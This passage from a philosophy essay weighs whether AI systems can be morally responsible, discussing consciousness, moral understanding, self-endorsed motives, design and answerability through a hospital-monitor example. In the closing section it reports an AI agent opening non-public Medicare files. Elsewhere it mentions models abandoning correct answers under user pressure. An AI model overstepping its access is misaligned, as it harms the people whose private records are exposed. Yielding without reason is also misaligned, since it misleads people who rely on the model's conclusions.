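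The design, which Baum and colleagues left to future work to test, leaves the hardest part of receptivity to people. The robot is given its list of morally relevant facts, so it does not discover that drowning matters morally. Its designers also specify which sequences of moves count as a rescue. The robot cannot assess whether a correction is right, and Baum and colleagues claim that its actions will be morally justified only on the assumption that the judge teaches it good reasons. A monitor built this way could learn from the nurse's corrections to rank Mrs Hale's possible danger above avoiding false alarms, but it would learn the opposite just as readily if an administrator who wanted quieter nights corrected it instead.

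## What else moral responsibility may require

Philosophers who are troubled by a robot that would learn bad rules as readily as good ones disagree about what it lacks. It may lack feelings, an understanding of why drowning is bad, the ability to question its own motives, motives that somebody else didn't give it, or the ability to answer for what it does. If responsibility requires any of these and the three capacities in step 1 do not supply it, step 4 is false.

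### Consciousness

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being without feelings cannot be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends without feeling pity, guilt or pain. Its ability to do good and harm would not be enough to make it responsible, since a hurricane can do both. Véliz regards algorithms as partial zombies, because they do some of the things people do, such as choosing whom to hire, and there is no good evidence that they feel anything.

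Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a moral reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it.
3. A being that cannot feel cannot care about anything.
4. So a being that cannot feel cannot be morally responsible.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It can't want to relieve the shopper's aching arms, because it has no desires and no idea what an aching arm feels like. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that feelings must play a part.

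Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent, with no way to make it conscious. By "conscious" she means that there is something it is like to be the robot. The robot could still store information and use it in reasoning. She argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

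Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker so you can write on a whiteboard usually doesn't either. Philosophers who now call themselves Humeans about desire mostly define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, the robot could want other people to be well and help them for that reason. If wanting someone to be well is enough for caring about her, this directly challenges the third step of the argument about zombies.

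The concept of pain is harder, since most of us learned it partly by being hurt. But we also apply it to other people, whose pain we do not feel. Semler thinks the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only knowledge of what pain feels like. She compares the robot to a blind person who has never seen red but has the concept of it and can learn that people associate it with anger.

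Véliz says that an agent must *feel* the pull of a moral reason to respond to it. Semler replies that people often feel this pull, but can also weigh things up coolly or decide against the stronger feeling. If we learned that a woman had made a series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by any feelings, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

Some experience may still be necessary as a starting point. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because that person has felt some kind of pain. Semler answers that experience doesn't take us as far as this suggests. Being sad from time to time isn't enough to understand depression. And we know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, and why, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. Our moral understanding must therefore rest mostly on knowledge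 of some other kind.

These examples show that an agent can judge an experience without having had a similar one. But everyone in them has felt something, as Semler acknowledges, so they don't show that an agent with no experience at all could make such judgments. A being that had never felt anything could learn that pain is bad, as it could learn that copper is a metal. The two philosophers disagree about whether this kind of knowledge would be enough, and no example involving ordinary people can settle the question. Semler mainly claims to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

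People blame a company for polluting a river even though they know the company itself has no experiences, as Courtenage (2023) points out in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*. This seems a quicker way to refute the claim that moral responsibility requires experiences, but Semler does not rest her case on companies because their members do have experiences.

Véliz also argues that no set of instructions can replace moral judgement. A programmer who wanted a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but then it would refuse to vaccinate children. She could add an exception for vaccinations, and the machine would go wrong in the next case she hadn't foreseen. This is a good objection to a system that works from a fixed list of rules, but a weaker one against a system that has learned from many examples. It also isn't really about consciousness,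 since a conscious official who followed the same list would make the same mistakes.

Neither philosopher's position supports step 4. If Véliz is right, a system could have all three capacities and still not be responsible, because it felt nothing. If Semler is right, it could be responsible without feeling anything, but it would also need moral concepts and moral understanding. She doesn't claim that any existing system has them.

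### Understanding why an act is wrong

A small boy may know that pulling the cat's tail is wrong because his mother told him. He understands *why* it is wrong only when he sees that it hurts the cat. He can then work out for himself that he shouldn't step on the dog.

Semler takes a more exact account of this from the philosopher Alison Hills, who lists several things that a person who understands why something is so can do. Take the night when the monitor discarded a true pulse reading of 240. It was wrong to leave Mrs Hale unattended, because she might have died and sending a nurse would have cost very little. If the monitor's language model understood this, it should be able to:

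- follow a nurse's explanation of why it was wrong;
- explain it in its own words;
- work out that it was wrong when given only the facts about the danger and the cost;
- supply those facts as the reason when told only that it was wrong;
- do the last two things in a case that is similar but not the same.

The similar cases are the most informative part of the test, because a model could produce the right explanation of a familiar case from memory. An engineer could ask about a pharmacist who suspects that a prescription is ten times too strong, but doesn't ring the doctor because it is nearly closing time. This case involves no monitor or pulse, but the pharmacist's silence is wrong for the same reason. The engineer could also keep the original details but remove the reason, for example by adding that the 240 came from a training dummy that somebody had left connected. A system that had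 learned only "never ignore a reading of 240" would still classify that silence as wrong, and its rule would not help it assess the pharmacist's case.

A fluent language model might do well on all of this without acting on it, as the experiment with the Spanish passage suggests. The engineer should therefore put the same cases to the whole monitor and see whether it calls anyone. If it correctly explains why a small risk of death outweighs a wasted walk, but then calls no one at 9 per cent, its explanation does not influence its decisions.

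A person's explanations can understate their moral understanding. A nurse may see at once that a colleague is treating a patient cruelly but be unable to say what is cruel about it. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Semler discusses, thinks that understanding morality is knowing right from wrong, which does not require being able to put it into words. On her account, feelings are one way to get this knowledge, but there are others.

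#### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths seem to be intelligent without understanding morality. Véliz describes them as people of normal and sometimes high intelligence who can discuss moral arguments but feel no guilt, shame or sympathy. She concludes that they cannot appreciate morality, and that making a machine more intelligent would not make it a moral agent.

Semler suggests two other explanations of how psychopaths behave. They may fully understand that what they do is wrong but not be moved by it, in which case they would still be moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may fail to respond to reasons because they are generally poor at governing their own conduct, not because they lack sympathy.

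Philosophers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but still reason and judge morally, so empathy cannot be necessary. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. She holds that psychopaths are good at working out feelings but don't share them, while autistic people share them but find it harder to work them out. If so, the comparison suggests that affective empathy is what matters. But Kennett and Aaltola describe autism differently, so their disagreement is partly about psychology. The comparison is also weak evidence about any one difference between the two groups, because they differ in many ways.

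It is also difficult to use psychopaths to show that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz says that a sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough for acting as a competent moral agent, and psychopaths have that sense. If they are still not moral agents, the reason is that they lack concern for other people, which sentience does not guarantee. Their case therefore supports requiring concern better than it supports requiring consciousness.

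Both philosophers think a responsible agent needs some moral understanding, a requirement step 1 does not mention. They disagree about what that understanding requires.

### Endorsing one's own motives

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who both want a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants his desire to stay clean to win. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him. The craving for the drug is a first-order desire, while the unwilling addict's wish is a second-order desire because it is about which of his desires should lead him to act. Frankfurt thought such wishes are essential to being a person, and that animals and very young children do not have them.

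If Frankfurt is right about persons, and only persons can be responsible, step 4 is false, since a wanton could satisfy step 1. The monitor has something like two aims, to catch emergencies and to avoid false alarms. Its threshold determines which aim prevails in a given case, and the monitor has no further state that favours either one.

An engineer could easily add such a state. She might store the instruction "catching emergencies should come first" and have the program lower its threshold whenever the two aims conflicted. This higher-order state would affect what the monitor did, but few people would say it made the monitor responsible. Gary Watson raised a similar objection to Frankfurt's account of people. A second-order desire is one more desire, and it's unclear why it should represent the person's own view any more than the first does. Adding a third-order desire to endorse the second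 would only raise the same question about the third.

People can also deserve praise or blame for acting on motives that they reject. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise anyway, because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being. In Véliz's example of blame, a calm person loses her temper one day and screams at her partner. She may not recognise herself in what she did, but she is still a moral agent and she did it.

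So a person can be morally responsible without endorsing the motive she acts on. But Huck and the woman who screamed can both think about their motives and might change them as a result. Neither example shows that a being without this ability could be responsible.

Véliz says algorithms do not have this ability. She describes programs that find customers for expensive colleges whose degrees are worth little to employers. The programs look for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. They can't ask whether it is right to prey on these people, and they can't leave for a better job. To the suggestion that a chess program just lacks the skills for other work, she replies that if it had moral objections to chess and could act on them, it could at least switch itself off in protest.

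She also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. That claim is harder to defend now because users can change a language model's answer with an argument, although some models also give way to users who offer none. A model can also criticise a task and decline to do it, but if its makers trained it to decline such tasks, its refusal doesn't show that it has assessed its own aims.

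The engineer could look for such an assessment by extending the nurse's test. The monitor's language model would be given a good argument that it puts too much weight on quiet nights, and a bad argument for the same conclusion. If only the good argument changed its calls, the model would be doing some of what Frankfurt had in mind. The model could do this only if it had some control over the threshold, and the monitor as built has none.

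### Where the motives came from

Even if a machine could question its aims, its makers would have given it both those aims and its ways of questioning them. Courtenage argues that this excuses the machine from moral responsibility. His argument depends on a distinction between limiting what people can do and controlling how they choose.

Suppose that X wants Z to suffer and that Y is in a position to harm her. In one version of the story, X secretly watches Y and will step in if Y is about to spare Z. Y wants to hurt Z and ruins her reputation, so X never intervenes. Y is to blame, even though X would not have let him spare her. In another version, X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of any plan except harming Z. Y again does what he wants, but X gave him that desire, and Courtenage thinks that Y is not to blame. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining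 control, because the person being controlled feels no constraint.

On this argument, a design does to a machine what X does to Y in the second version. It gives the machine its goal and its way of choosing between options, and the machine has no other values to compare them with. Companies also have designs, in their charters and policies, but they are made up of people with their own values who can rewrite the charter. The monitor's engineers and users can change the monitor, but they are not parts of it.

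Courtenage considers several ways a machine might escape its designers' influence. Adding randomness would not help, because a random choice is not an intention, and the designers would have chosen to add it. A machine that rewrote its own code would still judge each change by the values its designers gave it. He takes very general designs more seriously, such as a robot whose only instruction is to make people happy and to learn from them how to do it. He concedes that the designers' influence might then be weak enough for the robot to be responsible, but he doesn't say how weak it would have to be.

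Human beings do not choose their first motives either. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) observes that parents use rewards and disapproval to make children follow moral rules long before the children can see the point of them. The habit remains after the rewards stop. She describes this as a weak kind of programming because the person can still change course, and she cites an argument that sufficiently complex robots would be weakly programmed in the same sense. She also draws on Susan Wolf, who argues that we can praise people for their kindness even if they grew up to be incapable of cruelty.

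One possible way to distinguish upbringing from manipulation is by what parents and manipulators want. Good parents hope their daughter will come to judge their rules for herself, and she may reject some of them. A manipulator wants the victim never to have second thoughts. But this makes the difference depend on whether the daughter and the victim can now question their values. If a laboratory produced a being that could examine its values as well as the daughter can, and could give them up for good reasons, it would be hard to say why she is responsible and it is not. The history of a motive would then matter mainly as evidence of whether whoever has it can still question it.

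The comparison with Y is also inexact. X overrode values Y already had, but the monitor had no earlier values for its makers to override. X also specifies Y's new values in detail, while the makers of a neural network choose examples and a measure of success, and may be surprised by what the network learns. They therefore have less control than X, but that doesn't give the network any control of its own.

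The argument from design therefore leaves open whether some machines could be morally responsible. It does apply to the monitor, which can't reconsider the threshold its makers gave it.

### Being able to answer

Being responsible for something can also mean having to answer for it when someone asks. Sparrow et al. develop this idea from Robert Brandom's account of assertion. According to Brandom, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment. If I say that a rod is pure copper, I am also committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, and I am not entitled to say that it is pure aluminium. If you challenge me, I have to give you reasons. The commitment also applies to what I do. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but shows no sign of picking up her favourite toy and leaving has not fully understood what she said.

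Brandom contrasts people with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person. We can use its squawk as evidence, much as we use a gauge reading, but the parrot has not committed itself to anything, and nobody can ask it to justify the squawk. Sparrow et al. put AI outputs in the same class. They grant that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and are not green, but they say it could not stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop.

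The point about stopping depends on what engineers connect the model to. A language model that controls the monitor's alarm can act on what it writes, and one can test whether it does. The remaining point, about being held responsible, is what is in dispute. The argument's premise is that machines are not responsible, and its conclusion is that they cannot make assertions, so using it to prove that machines are not responsible would be circular.

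Sparrow et al. have a separate argument for the premise. They hold that we can make sense of blaming someone only if we can imagine her feeling remorse, and can imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed her unjustly. We use her face and tone of voice to tell remorse from annoyance at being caught. If something that looked like a filing cabinet claimed to feel remorse, we could not make that distinction or tell whether we had succeeded in punishing it. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who emphasised how much our talk about other minds depends on the human face and body.

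They admit that the details are controversial. A woman with a paralysed face and a flat voice can still feel remorse, and her friends can recognise it over the years in what she says and how she tries to make amends. This suggests a face is one source of evidence among several. They could reply that her friends understand her because they have known many people whose faces do move. Even if that is true, it explains how we learned to recognise remorse, not why a being we could not read must be incapable of it.

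#### Whether sensitivity to blame is enough

Gogoshin sets a much lower standard for moral responsibility, based on what blame does. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and the man turns up the next time. He may have come to see why promises matter, or he may only want to avoid another unpleasant scene. Other people cannot tell which, and they rarely ask as long as he keeps turning up. Gogoshin concludes that our practice of blaming people requires them to be sensitive to approval and disapproval, but not to respond to moral reasons. On her account, a robot would not even need to feel the sting of disapproval. It would be responsible in her sense if it could reliably follow the moral norms that apply to its role.

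This describes much of everyday blame rather well. But it has the awkward consequence, which Gogoshin accepts, that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. Most of us would hesitate to excuse a man's tenth fraud because he had already committed nine. Sensitivity to disapproval is also easy to produce. A language model that drops a correct answer as soon as a user objects is extremely sensitive to disapproval, and this makes it less fit to answer for its conclusions.

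She distinguishes this kind of responsibility from deserving blame, which she agrees requires knowledge and control, or an ability to identify with one's actions. The five-step argument is about deserving blame, so her robots could be responsible in her sense even if step 5 is false.

Foreseeable robots could not feel guilty or be forgiven, and she allows that blaming them might create what she calls a "blame vacuum". Part of her answer is that deserving blame is different from being worth blaming. That is correct in general. It may be useless to reproach a dying man for an old theft, but he may still be guilty of it. So the monitor is not necessarily blameless just because scolding it seems silly.

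### Who answers in practice

In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People affected by such an incident need somebody to explain what happened, prevent it from happening again and put right any harm. An agent could write an explanation and even an apology, but it could not pay compensation and would not decide whether anyone ran it again. A company or a government department can do these things, which is reason enough to direct questions about the incident to them.

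Véliz expects those wronged by an algorithm to seek redress from the people who designed it, deployed it and were supposed to supervise it. She fears that if we treated algorithms as moral agents, these people would escape blame and become more reckless. That is a good reason to keep holding them accountable, but it isn't evidence about whether an algorithm is a moral agent. We can also blame one party without excusing another, as when two burglars are guilty of the same burglary.

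The same holds when people rely on a machine's output. Sparrow et al. say that somebody has to vouch for that output before others can treat it as a reason. If a doctor acted on the monitor's note and was later asked why, she could not justify her decision by citing the note alone. She could answer that the monitor had been reliable for years on patients like this one, even if she did not know how it worked. Her position in the hospital gives her the duty to have such an answer, whether or not the monitor could also be to blame.

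A hospital has to answer for a nurse's mistake, just as an owner has to answer for a dog that bites a visitor. The nurse may deserve blame too, but the dog does not. So if OpenAI answers for its agent, that alone does not show whether the agent could also deserve blame.
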